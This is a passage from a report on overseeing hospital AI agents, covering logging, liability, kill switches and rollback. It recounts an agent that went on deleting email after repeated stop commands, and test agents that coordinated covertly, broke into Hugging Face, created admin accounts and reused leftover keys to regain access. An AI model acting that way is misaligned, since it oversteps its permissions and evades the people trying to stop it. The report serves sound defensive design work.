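Explanations given later are weaker still. A model usually keeps no memory of a decision apart from the text it can read, so it would have to work out an explanation from the log, much as a different model would. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, warns that an agent's confident narrative can encourage automation bias. This risk applies to investigators as well as reviewers.

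The assumptions that Wang's software saves before an action are more useful, because people can check them. If the order writer recorded "the medication list is current", the date on the list shows that this was doubtful. But neither the record nor the date proves that the assumption caused the order.

A better test is to change one thing and run the step again. The hospital could give the interaction checker the same input with trimethoprim added to the list. If it raised a warning in 19 of 20 runs, the outdated list probably explains why it found no problem. If it raised one in only three, it would probably have missed the interaction anyway. The hospital needs to repeat the run because an agent can behave differently each time. The test also requires the original inputs and the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

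### Who answers for the order?

Finding the faulty step does not establish which person or organisation is responsible. According to Jenkins and colleagues, existing laws assign duties by role and sector, but those roles don't fit neatly onto a chain of models, tools and agents from different suppliers. The revised EU Product Liability Directive, for instance, allows software to count as a product for no-fault liability. An injured person then does not have to prove negligence, but somebody still has to work out whose software was defective.

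One way to divide responsibility is to ask what each party controlled:

| Party | What it controlled | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer (Pharmacist B) | Whether to approve this order | The screen, the time available, the choices offered |
| Deployer (the hospital) | Staffing, rules and which records the agents could search | Rotas, queue lengths, approved rules, earlier complaints |
| Agent builder | How the agents searched and what the screen displayed | Design decisions, test results, software versions |
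| Model supplier | The model, its updates and what customers knew about its limits | Model versions, notices of changes, known faults |

More than one party can be responsible. If the builder knew that the record reader ignored outside letters and told the hospital, the hospital should have changed the process or warned the pharmacists. If the builder knew and didn't tell the hospital, the builder is more responsible. The hospital may need the builder's records to find out which happened, so it should make sure, before anything goes wrong, that its contract guarantees access to them.

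Better records could also make it easier to blame a rushed reviewer who had little real control. Pharmacist B's signed approval is easy to find, while the decision to allow 11 seconds per review might appear only in the minutes of a budget meeting.

Jenkins and colleagues say that effective oversight requires the responsible person or organisation to be able to intervene, to understand the situation, to have the authority to act and to have procedures to follow. Pharmacist B could reject the order and had the authority to do so, but the screen hid the main danger. Wang's classification would still list this approval as a pre-execution gate, because the classification covers only the technical power to stop an action. The evidence record must therefore also include what the screen showed, how long the pharmacist spent on the review and how long the queue was.

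This doesn't excuse every reviewer. If the screen had stated that nobody had opened the clinic's letter, and Pharmacist B had been given three minutes to read it, approving the order without looking would have been a professional failure. The hospital should determine which case applies before it disciplines anyone. It should also keep the timing data out of routine performance reviews, because pharmacists who know that managers are timing them may leave a request open just to appear careful.

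### When nobody hears for months

Even good records don't help until someone reads them and tells the people affected. In an incident involving OpenAI, a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June 2026. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September, and OpenAI admitted it on 6 October, 26 days after that.

These dates don't show how much of the 84 days passed before anyone noticed the access and how much passed between then and telling the government. Slow detection calls for better monitoring, while slow reporting calls for a deadline and a person responsible for meeting it. An incident record should give separate times for the event, its discovery, the decision to report it and each notice sent. If the prescription service ran every day with an undetected fault, it would handle 100,800 orders in 84 days.

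Delay also affects how long logs must be kept. If an organisation had deleted its logs after 30 days, entries from 18 June would have been gone by 18 July, almost eight weeks before the Australian government heard about the access. With a 90-day limit, they would have lasted until 16 September, only six days after the government found out.

### Privacy and retention

Keeping every record forever would solve that problem but put patients' privacy at risk. The methotrexate record links a named patient to a drug, a blood test and possibly a lawsuit. A complete set of such records would be a second medical archive, and staff who investigate software faults might have access to it. Jenkins and colleagues call this conflict between accountability and privacy a paradox and argue that engineering alone cannot resolve it, because someone has to judge how much exposure is justified.

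They suggest layered records, with access based on a person's role. The hospital could give engineers the trace, the software versions and the timings, but not the patient's name or diagnosis. An investigator could open the clinical details for one case, and the system would record that access too. Instead of a copy of the clinic's letter, the evidence record could contain the letter's hash and a link to the letter, so that the investigator could confirm that the letter in the chart had not changed.

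But hashing patient numbers is a poor way to hide patients' identities. With only 40,000 charts, anyone who knows the numbers can hash them all and find the match. The hospital should use random identifiers and keep the list that links them to patients apart from the records.

Deletion also has to work with the hash chain. Tallam notes that an organisation must either keep enough proof to verify the remaining records or accept a date before which it can no longer check that the set is complete. In the three-entry example, the hospital could delete the text of entry 1 but keep its hash, 7c1. It could then still verify entries 2 and 3.

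The hospital can also keep some records longer than others. It could delete records of routine tool calls once the legal minimum has passed, and keep orders, approvals and the screens they were based on for as long as the patient's medical record. When someone reports an incident, staff should suspend deletion of every record with the incident's trace identifier, including those that the agent builder and model supplier hold.

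## Stopping agents and undoing their actions

Suppose an investigation shows that the record reader has been skipping letters from outside clinics. The service keeps running while staff read the logs, so the next methotrexate order may have the same fault. Someone has to decide how much of the service to stop, and then deal with the orders that have already gone out.

### From one order to every agent

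The hospital can hold a single order, shut down every agent it runs, or choose something in between. It should settle in advance who may do each of these and who may restart the work:

| Intervention | Who may order it | What it leaves behind | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one action | Any pharmacist, or software applying a rule | One waiting order, with the rest of the service running | A pharmacist approves or rejects the order |
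| Suspend one agent | Any pharmacist, the on-call engineer, or software after an alarm | Half-finished renewals and a growing queue | The agent's accountable owner approves a restart once staff have checked the unfinished work |
| Withdraw one permission | The person who granted it, or the chief pharmacist | Agents that still run but fail at any step that needs the permission | Someone who holds the permission delegates it again |
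| Halt a workflow | The duty pharmacist or the chief pharmacist | Requests stuck at every stage, some with an order placed but no message to the patient | Staff compare the pharmacy's list with the control plane's, then release requests in batches |
| Shut down all agents | The duty hospital manager or the head of security | No agents working in any department, and credentials that may still be valid | Each service restarts separately after its owner confirms that staff have fixed the cause |

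Withdrawing a permission can affect more agents than suspending a single agent, because every agent further down the delegation chain loses the permission too. The hospital can also withdraw a much narrower permission, such as the one to renew methotrexate, without affecting other renewals.

Stopping an agent should take less authority than restarting it. If a pharmacist suspends the order-writing agent by mistake for ten minutes, 25 orders are late, but if someone restarts it too early, patients may receive the wrong drugs. Software may therefore stop an agent, but no agent should be able to lift a stop.

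When the order writer restarts, it may resubmit an order it sent just before stopping if it never received the pharmacy's reply. A doctor may also have changed a prescription while the order writer was stopped, so the software should recheck every waiting order against the current prescription.

### An agent that carried on

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said an open-source agent called OpenClaw had started deleting her email. She had tried it on a practice inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, but not to act until she told it to.

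Willison (2026), a software blogger, reproduced a Meta AI director's post and described her screenshot. At 6:00 pm, she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02 and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one that would have moved every older message not on a list to the trash. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later screenshot in which she told the agent that it stopped only when she killed every process on the machine.

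Yue explains that her real inbox was too big. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software shortened the earlier conversation to make room (a step called compaction), and her instruction to wait disappeared. Yan concludes that an instruction in plain language is not necessarily an enforced limit, and that a person who steps in later may be too late. If the agent's credential had let it read messages but not delete them, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

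Her attempts to stop the agent had a similar weakness, because she typed them into the same conversation the agent was working from. In a test version dated the day after her post, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases its software treats as a stop command. This helps, but the phrase has to be the whole message, so a longer request to stop might still not work. The agent also apologised and promised that it would not happen again, but that promise does not limit what it does next time.

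The hospital's stop control should therefore bypass the agents. When a pharmacist presses it, the gateway should refuse the order writer's calls, however the order writer responds to the stop signal. The control also has to work from wherever the pharmacist is likely to be, and staff need a less drastic option than switching off the whole computer.

### Work that continues after an agent stops

Suspending one agent may not stop the work it has already handed out. Suppose the coordinator passes 100 renewals to the order writer and the hospital suspends the coordinator a minute later. The order writer still has its instructions and a valid credential, so it will work through the remaining orders for almost 40 minutes. Any temporary agent the coordinator created to help with the backlog will also keep working.

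If the hospital suspends the order writer instead, the coordinator keeps adding tasks to the order writer's queue. After an hour, 150 renewals are waiting. Unless staff also hold the queue, the order writer will start on them as soon as it restarts.

OpenClaw (2026) had dealt with a version of this problem in an update earlier in February. Before resetting a session, its software aborts the active run and clears the work queued behind it. If the run does not stop in time, the software returns an error instead of reporting success. The hospital also needs confirmation that a run has stopped, but clearing the queue would lose patients' requests, so it should freeze the queue and keep a list of what is in it.

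To stop an agent completely, the control plane has to follow the delegation chain. It would use the trace identifiers and the register to find every task and agent whose authority came through the suspended agent. It would then withdraw that authority, freeze the queues and refuse to register new agents for the same work. Staff must also look for scheduled jobs and automatic retries, which may start again hours later even if no agent has run in the meantime.

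### How many orders get through?

The order writer submits 2.5 orders a minute. The number it submits after a fault begins is:

N = 2.5 × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

Here t₁ is the time in minutes until someone notices the fault, t₂ is the time they take to decide on a stop, and t₃ is the time until the stop takes effect.

Suppose the hospital stops issuing new credentials to the order writer, but its current one remains valid for another 15 minutes. At 2.5 orders per minute, the order writer can submit about 38 more orders after the decision to stop. This is the worst case for a credential that lasts 15 minutes. If the decision comes at a random moment, the credential will have 7.5 minutes left on average, enough for about 19 orders.

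The alternative is to check before every order that the order writer still has permission. This prevents nearly all of the 38 orders, although one that passed the check just before the withdrawal may still go through. The signature checks that Rajagopalan and Rao timed add almost no delay. Asking a central register about recent withdrawals would take longer, but at one order every 24 seconds there is ample time for it.

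Noticing and deciding take time as well. If staff need ten minutes to notice the fault and five to decide, the totals are:

| Arrangement | Notice | Decide | Take effect | Orders submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential valid for 15 more minutes | 10 min | 5 min | 15 min | 75 |
| Credential valid for 5 more minutes | 10 min | 5 min | 5 min | 50 |
| Permission check before every order | 10 min | 5 min | Almost none | 38 |
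| Permission check, with an automatic hold two minutes after the fault begins | 2 min | None | Almost none | 5 |

The permission check halves the total, but 38 orders still go out before anyone makes a decision. To reduce that number, the hospital needs to improve its alarms and let software hold orders before a person has worked out what is wrong. An automatic hold works only for faults that software can recognise, such as a sudden run of identical doses, and would not help with a letter that none of the agents opened.

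Short-lived credentials are still useful as a backup because they expire even if a network failure prevents a withdrawal from reaching the pharmacy system.

### Rollback and compensating actions

Once the order writer has stopped, staff have to deal with the orders it submitted. Rollback restores the state that existed before an action. For example, if the order writer has reduced a patient's remaining repeats from three to two but hasn't sent the order yet, software can set the number back to three, and nothing else needs undoing.

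After the pharmacy receives the order, resetting the hospital's database would only make its records wrong, because the pharmacy would still pack the tablets. The hospital then needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a cancellation. Tallam uses "roll back" for both database resets and compensating actions, but they can fail in different ways. Restoring the whole database to its state at 14:40 would erase any urgent orders that pharmacists had entered by hand since then. A cancellation can arrive too late, or deprive a patient of a correctly prescribed drug.

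When an agent stops affects which remedies are available. Suppose a fault begins at 14:40, staff notice it at 14:50 and decide to stop the order writer at 14:55, and the courier collects at 15:00. If the order writer's credential lasts until 15:10, it keeps running until then and writes 75 orders. The courier takes 50 of them, and staff can cancel only the other 25. With a check before every order, the order writer stops at 14:55, when all 38 orders are still in the pharmacy and someone has five minutes to ask the courier to wait.

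Asking the courier to wait is better than cancelling all 38 orders. If one in ten is faulty, cancelling would stop about four bad orders and 34 good ones. A hold gives the pharmacists time to find the faulty ones, and checking all 38 at three minutes each would take just under two hours of combined work.

The hospital shouldn't rely on the suspended agent to undo its own actions. The coordinator in the earlier delegation example can cancel orders, but it may have contributed to the problem. An ordinary program that holds or cancels every order a named agent placed between two times would be safer, as long as staff have tried it before they need it. The messenger may also have told patients that their tablets are on the way, so those patients would need a second message.

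### What nobody can take back

Neither stopping an agent nor trying to undo its actions can recover a tablet that a patient has swallowed or make a relative forget a psychiatric diagnosis. Missing a dose of insulin can also do damage that a later dose won't repair. Deleting email is often less serious, because most email services keep messages in the trash for a while unless someone empties it.

For actions that can't be undone, the hospital has to rely on checks beforehand. It can require a pharmacist's decision for the most dangerous ones, but for text messages a delay is less of a burden. If messages are held for 30 minutes and staff usually stop a fault within 15, staff can usually delete the bad messages before they are sent. In general, the delay should be longer than the time staff need to notice a fault, decide what to do, stop the agent and clean up.

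Limiting the number of orders also helps. The gateway could block the order writer from submitting more than ten methotrexate orders an hour without a pharmacist's agreement, so that one fault cannot reach every patient who takes the drug.

Delays and limits do little about faults that stay hidden. A patient prescribed methotrexate and trimethoprim together may fall ill a week after the order, when any reasonable delay has run out. Someone has to catch that error before the order goes ahead, which is a reason for reviewers to focus on the actions whose faults would take longest to appear.

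### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, had three investigators at OpenAI for six days. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, so the counts are approximate.

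OpenAI's technical report gives this account of what its staff knew:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board in early July |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which they traced to ExploitGym and the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
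| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of a shared software service | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of a break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual use of internal accounts | They began stopping the test at 17:37 |
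| 20 July | Evidence that its agents had taken part in the attack | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked new runs of the test |

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered its agents' role a week after it ended. By then, Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access itself. Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the table rests largely on OpenAI's own account, although the company says it hired outside advisers to validate key findings.

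The staff had warnings, including an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, which responders traced to the right test. But they had no rule that unexplained contact between supposedly isolated agents was enough to stop a run. They intervened on 5 July, but the tests resumed two days later on a rebuilt service, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Some of those agents used a model that had trained while the earlier board existed, so rebuilding the service had not changed what the model had learned to try.

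Even after the alert on 19 July, staff took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At the prescription service's pace, the same delay would allow about 835 orders.

Besides ending the runs, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, including one that lasted more than seven hours after the stop began. Earlier on 19 July, agents running on a different model in a separate test had found keys that previous agents left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved. It then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July. A complete register would have made that version easier to find.

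The attack also continued without its central coordinators. A large share of the agents, including every central coordinator METR had identified, stopped at the start of 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. Activity fell sharply, but other agents were still copying Hugging Face's source code the next day.

### What carries over from a test

OpenAI was testing these agents on breaking into software, and had switched off its normal safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A hospital therefore can't infer from this test that more than half of any group of agents that can exchange messages will join an attack. An order writer that can use only one pharmacy tool has far fewer ways to cause trouble.

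OpenAI reports that, in early experiments, the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task when they ran with the instructions and software that its products use. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Both claims rest on tests that OpenAI designed itself after it knew what had happened. An alert also doesn't by itself stop an agent, as the events of 27 June showed.

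The oversight problems carry over better. The agents shared a software service and a credential, much like the hospital's hypothetical "renewals" account. Different teams saw different parts of the problem, and the people with the power to act did not see enough of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

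ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent came from these 198. Impossible tasks may be a problem in ordinary deployments too. For example, a hospital agent might be asked to process a renewal that needs a letter nobody can find. It should have an approved way to report that it cannot finish, because an agent that keeps trying may look for an unintended way to complete the task.

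### The harm of stopping

Stopping the agents also affects patients who need their prescriptions renewed. If the hospital halts all renewals for a day, 1,200 orders wait. Suppose 5 per cent of those patients, or 60 people, will run out of a drug before the next day, and a pharmacist needs nine minutes to renew a prescription by hand. The urgent cases would take nine hours, half the pharmacist time available. The pharmacists could use the other half to handle another 60 requests, leaving 1,080 for the next day. They can work this way briefly, but only if they know which patients to help first, so the list of who is about to run out has to remain available even when the agents and the control plane are down.

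The hospital may need to bring in extra pharmacists and give them access quickly. In an emergency, administrators of Rajagopalan and Rao's system can create a temporary group whose permissions expire, but nobody can override the system's rules. The hospital could prepare such a group in advance and set its access to end at midnight, so nobody has to remember to revoke it.

If staff know the cause of a problem, a narrow stop does less harm than halting the whole workflow. For example, if the agent that reads patient records is ignoring outside letters, the hospital could withdraw permission to renew methotrexate, warfarin and other drugs with dangerous interactions, while still allowing renewals of blood-pressure tablets with few interactions. If staff don't know the cause, or if an agent may have credentials it shouldn't, a narrow stop could miss the problem, so it is safer to halt the whole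 workflow and reopen it one group of drugs at a time.

People will usually have reasons to wait for more evidence before stopping an agent. Stopping ExploitGym on 27 June would have delayed research but left no patient without medicine, and the on-call staff still let it run. A duty pharmacist who knows that a halt will hurt people has more reason to hesitate. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responds, and on clearer rules about who may pause work and who may approve restarting it.

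In the prescription service, the order writer would produce another 75 orders if it kept running during a 30-minute investigation. Holding those orders would delay them by half an hour, which most patients would never notice. The hospital should therefore hold the orders before it starts investigating, and have a pharmacist enter any that can't wait.

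## Designs proposed for healthcare, finance, industry and government

The prescription service has five agents and a handful of people responsible for them, but a large hospital may have dozens of agents, bought by different departments from different suppliers. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, call this agent sprawl. Departments duplicate one another's agents, nobody is sure who owns them, and agents keep their permissions after the work that justified them has ended.

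Banks, factories and government offices can have the same problems with AI agents. They need different remedies because a misdirected payment, an overheated reactor and a leaked file differ in how long staff have to catch the mistake and in who is accountable for it.

Most of the healthcare designs are still conceptual. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources and found that only 12 concerned systems with real agentic abilities, such as using tools or carrying out several steps. The review missed work published after its search ended in June 2025, but *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) also treats agents that act with little human review as mainly an emerging risk, beyond what most current clinical systems do.

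### One register for the whole hospital

Prakash and colleagues propose a control plane with five layers:

| Layer | What it does | In a hospital with many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Lists every agent with its certificate, its clinical scope of practice and the person or unit liable for it | Shows that two departments have bought agents for the same job |
| Orchestration and mediation | Settles conflicts between agents by fixed priorities | Decides between an agent that wants to free a bed and one that has detected a possible infection |
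| Context and memory | Limits the patient information that agents receive and keep | Stops a billing agent from remembering psychiatric notes |
| Runtime enforcement | Applies policies and contains the triggers for a kill switch | Halts an agent that opens far more charts than its work requires |
| Lifecycle management | Updates and retires agents, and withdraws their credentials when they retire | Removes a supplier's access to charts on the day a trial ends |

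A clinical scope of practice normally describes what a nurse or pharmacist may do. Applying the idea to agents makes the register readable to clinicians. They may not know what a particular software permission allows, but they know the difference between renewing a prescription and starting a new drug.

The mediation layer puts clinical outcomes ahead of administrative costs. This rule settles the dispute over the bed, but it doesn't help when both agents have clinical reasons. If one agent recommends a blood thinner to prevent a stroke and another warns of bleeding, a doctor has to weigh the two risks for that patient.

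The last layer withdraws an agent's credentials when the agent is retired, so closing a project also ends its access. This step is easy to forget because staff notice when a new agent can't open a chart, but nobody complains when a retired one still can.

Frehywot and Vovides (2026), in *Domain Knowledge Plus AI Fluency*, call for a very similar control plane, with registries, least-privilege access to tools, continuous logging and human authorisation gates for consequential acts. They cite Prakash and colleagues for this design, so the two papers don't count as independent support. They add that the hospital should name who may override an agent and set the thresholds for escalation in advance, because a token checkpoint is not enough.

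### What the simulation can tell a hospital

Prakash and colleagues tested their framework on three synthetic healthcare organisations, one small, one medium and one large. They compared it with no governance, with a registry alone and with a simplified version of NIST's risk framework. The simulation ran for six monthly steps, with random incidents, and tracked seven measures. Organisations using the full framework had 56 to 63 per cent fewer incidents than those with no governance. Its largest advantage over the simplified NIST framework was in withdrawing credentials.

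These results depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions about how often incidents happen, how often each arrangement detects them and how quickly staff adopt it. The researchers acknowledge that the framework gains most from automated retirement, policy enforcement and protection of patient data, which the two rival arrangements do not explicitly include. If researchers assume that a control catches more incidents, their simulation will produce fewer incidents. Varying the assumptions can test whether the ranking holds, but not whether any of the assumed values are right.

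Two of the less favourable results may be more useful to a hospital. When adoption stalled, about 80 per cent of the benefit disappeared. For example, if the full framework would have prevented 60 per cent of incidents, a stalled one would prevent about 12 per cent. The simulated organisations also progressed slowly. Even with the full framework, only 18 to 21 per cent of runs reached the second of four levels on the companion maturity scale, which requires only basic controls such as managed identities, shared access rules and logging.

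The framework is based on a selective reading of standards and research, checked in informal conversations with people who run hospital technology and security. It consists of a design and a simulation, and a hospital that adopts it should expect to find problems that neither revealed.

### Sorting clinical actions by risk

A register can record an agent's scope of practice, but somebody still has to decide what that scope should be. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, offer a scheme for kidney care. It sorts actions by how much harm a mistake could do to the patient:

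| Clinical risk | What the agent may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Act automatically within limits the hospital has set | Watch laboratory values, spot missing tests, organise records, draft documents |
| Moderate | Propose an action and wait for a clinician to confirm it | Adjust a drug according to a guideline, refer a patient to a kidney specialist, order another test |
| High | Give information only, while a clinician decides and acts | Start or stop drugs that suppress the immune system, change a dialysis prescription in a way that could affect blood pressure, escalate the care of a critically ill patient |

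In many systems, the agent can add only drafts and suggested orders to the patient's record, and a clinician has to authorise them. This makes confirmation easy to enforce, because an order has no effect until someone signs it. Thongprayoon and colleagues also want clinicians to be able to reject or change an agent's actions easily, and they regard overrides as a normal part of the work. If a hospital treated each override as a fault, its staff would learn to stop making them.

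The table doesn't clearly classify an unchanged renewal of a blood-pressure tablet, which results in a patient receiving a drug but isn't an adjustment. If the hospital rated it moderate risk, pharmacists would have to confirm all 1,200 orders a day and would again have 54 seconds for each. If the hospital rated it low risk, software could release the order unless another rule sent it to a pharmacist. The scheme lets thresholds vary between institutions and settings, so the hospital has to choose the rating and defend its choice.

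The low-risk row may also understate the risk of organising records. This work doesn't change a patient's treatment directly, but clinicians base their decisions on the records. In the methotrexate case, the record reader caused the harm by leaving out a letter, and the scheme would describe its job as "organising records". A hospital could let an agent organise records without approval and still test it as strictly as the agents that propose drugs.

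### Limits written into ordinary software

Thongprayoon and colleagues add fixed limits that the language model cannot override. One forbids prescribing potassium when the patient's blood potassium is above 5.5 milliequivalents per litre. Another forbids drugs that can damage the kidneys when the patient's estimated filtration rate, a measure of kidney function, is below 30.

The potassium limit also has to work for patients who may have no recent test. A program that refuses an order only when it finds a result above 5.5 would let these patients' orders through. A safer program would allow an order only if the patient has a recent result of 5.5 or lower. The kidney specialists would have to define "recent", which could mean a few hours in intensive care and several weeks in a clinic.

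The second limit needs an exception for tacrolimus, which many transplant patients take to stop their bodies rejecting the new kidney, but which can also damage kidneys. Applied literally, the limit would block the drug for a patient whose transplanted kidney is already working poorly, and stopping it suddenly could make them lose the kidney. The software should therefore hold such an order for a transplant doctor instead of refusing it. The limit would still be effective because the model couldn't release the order alone.

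Thongprayoon and colleagues propose that the decision log show the inputs, the limits that applied and the reasoning behind each action. The inputs and limits are solid evidence, but the reasoning is weaker, as is any explanation an agent gives of itself. They also advise against letting an agent learn from clinicians' decisions while it is treating patients. Instead, developers should collect those decisions, use them to prepare an update and test it before release, so that the agent in use is always the version the hospital tested.

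This scheme is a conceptual roadmap based on a literature review. It has not been tested in a trial, and even kidney specialists might disagree about where some actions belong.

### From the patient's data to the incident review

In *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 articles on the ethics of multi-agent systems and arranged the safeguards they found in layers that follow the stages of the system's use. The first layer is the information that enters the system, and the second is the agents' work on it. The third is clinicians, who have review points, the power to override and a duty to tell patients. The next consists of the hospital's audit logs, ethics reviews and division of accountability. After deployment, staff review incidents and use what they learn to change the system.

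For tasks within those layers, Xie and colleagues describe tiers much like those for kidney care, but sort actions by reversibility as well as risk. They would escalate a case when it crosses a clinical boundary, when an agent's confidence falls too low or when agents disagree. Disagreement is a useful trigger because ordinary software can detect it, for example when one agent reads a dose as daily and another as weekly.

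Agreement among agents means much less when they share a source. If three agents rely on the same outdated medication list, they will agree and all be wrong. The review warns that clinicians find it hard to challenge a recommendation that several agents seem to share. The pharmacist's screen should therefore show which sources the agents used and leave out the number of agents in favour.

The review also sets out a minimum log entry: the agent's identity and role, what prompted it to act, what it produced, how confident it was, which agent used the result, and whether anyone overrode or escalated it. Recording which agent used the result would save time after an error, because if the hospital discovered that a medication list was wrong, it could search for every agent that had relied on it. But the entry has no field for what the reviewer saw, so it wouldn't have recorded that Pharmacist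 B's screen hid the unopened letter.

This framework includes telling patients when software has acted for them, a step that designs for other sectors tend to lack. A patient whose tablets arrive as usual cannot know that software renewed the prescription. The hospital could say so in its message and offer a pharmacist's review. If 3 per cent of patients accepted, the hospital would receive 36 requests a day. At nine minutes each, the reviews would take more than five of the 18 hours available, so the hospital should add staff before it makes the offer.

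The review mentions Thurzo's proposal for an "Ethical AI Officer", who would audit agents before deployment and watch their logs afterwards, like an aviation safety inspector. The officer could find faults that recur across thousands of orders, which a pharmacist looking at one order would miss. But the officer would need the power to stop a purchase or suspend an agent, and the hospital would have to protect an officer who used it.

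Xie and colleagues call their framework a conceptual summary, not a fixed technical blueprint. Li and colleagues likewise describe their framework for China as a proposal that needs evaluation. Only four of their 58 sources discussed human oversight in any depth, while 41 discussed safety and reliability. Evidence is therefore scarcest on human oversight, which a hospital most needs to understand when it designs its review process.

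### When the law names the doctor

China's 2022 rules for online diagnosis prohibit automatically generated prescriptions and require an identifiable physician to remain responsible for each prescription. The other designs leave this question to hospitals. Li and colleagues describe the rule as a boundary between helping with a decision and taking an action that only a person may take.

Under a rule like this, the order writer could prepare a prescription but not issue it. The control plane would have to tie each prescription to a particular doctor's decision, so a shared account or a standing approval for a whole category of drugs would not be enough. The doctor would also have to examine the case for the rule to protect the patient.

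Other countries cover this with several bodies of rules. In the United States, according to Li and colleagues, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI in medical devices, while separate federal and state laws cover privacy, professional responsibility and liability. Japan relies more on guidelines that organisations apply and revise themselves.

The FDA also lets makers of AI devices agree with it in advance on some future changes. Yang and colleagues consider this important progress but point out that it suits planned, limited changes. A supplier can plan to retrain a model on new scans each year, but would find it harder to describe beforehand how five agents will behave together after one of them receives a new language model. The hospital may therefore have to test the combination itself, even when every supplier has followed its plan.

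### What clinicians expect from agents

These designs assume that clinicians will supervise agents, so clinicians' views of that job matter. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany by video, for 30 to 45 minutes each, between November 2025 and February 2026. They coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes through repeated reading and discussion, a method called reflexive thematic analysis. A second researcher reviewed five of the 25 transcripts to challenge the initial interpretation.

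Participants volunteered after their clinics passed on an invitation, so people with strong views may have been more likely to take part. The interviewer gave everyone the same definition of agentic AI beforehand, and most of the discussion was about systems the participants had not used. The study is good evidence of what these 25 people hoped and feared, but it can't show how much work agents save or create, or how many clinicians share a view.

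Both groups were fairly comfortable handing over appointments, documentation and coordination. They were more worried about tasks involving risk, uncertainty or professional judgement. This division roughly matches the tiers proposed for kidney care, although the participants based it on their own experience of the work.

They doubted that delegating a task would make it disappear. "The work doesn’t really go away. It just shifts," one nurse said. Mache and colleagues call the checking, correcting and watching that automation brings second-order workload. A hospital could estimate its effect with a simple formula:

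T = N × (s − q × v)

T is the time saved each day, N is the number of orders, s is the time saved on each order, q is the share that someone checks and v is the time each check takes. Suppose the agents save two minutes on each of the 1,200 orders. The hospital still saves 25 hours a day if pharmacists check a quarter of the orders for three minutes each, but it saves no time if they check every order for two minutes.

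Work can be divided unfairly even when total hours fall. Clerks and nurses might have done the 40 hours of routine work, while pharmacists do all 15 hours of checking. The hospital would then save time overall but still wear out the people its safety depends on.

Physicians and nurses also expected to remain responsible for whatever the agents did. Physicians spoke more about answering for a bad outcome, while nurses spoke more about noticing the problem and dealing with the patient, who would come to them whoever had made the decision. This fits Xie and colleagues' report that people in experiments on human–AI teams blamed themselves for failures and credited the system with successes.

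One nurse worried about never being able to disconnect from work, because the agents would keep running after a shift. A hospital can address this by naming the person watching the agents at every hour, requiring a formal handover, and stopping alerts to nurses who have gone home. Participants also wanted training, a way to disagree with the system and a say in how the hospital introduced it.

Frehywot and Vovides worry that, in the longer term, clinicians who always see an agent's answer first will lose the skill to judge it, and that trainees may never acquire it. They would require clinicians to reason through a case on their own before seeing the agent's recommendation, and to practise periodically with the AI switched off. In the prescription service, such practice would also prepare pharmacists to renew drugs without the agents if the hospital ever has to halt all renewals.

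They also describe a simple fallback for clinics with unreliable electricity. Staff follow a card kept beside the tablet, using the full model when power is stable, a lighter one when it is intermittent and a paper procedure during a blackout. A hospital with reliable electricity could use the same idea for its control plane, with a card for each state and someone authorised to switch between states.

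### Independent validation in finance

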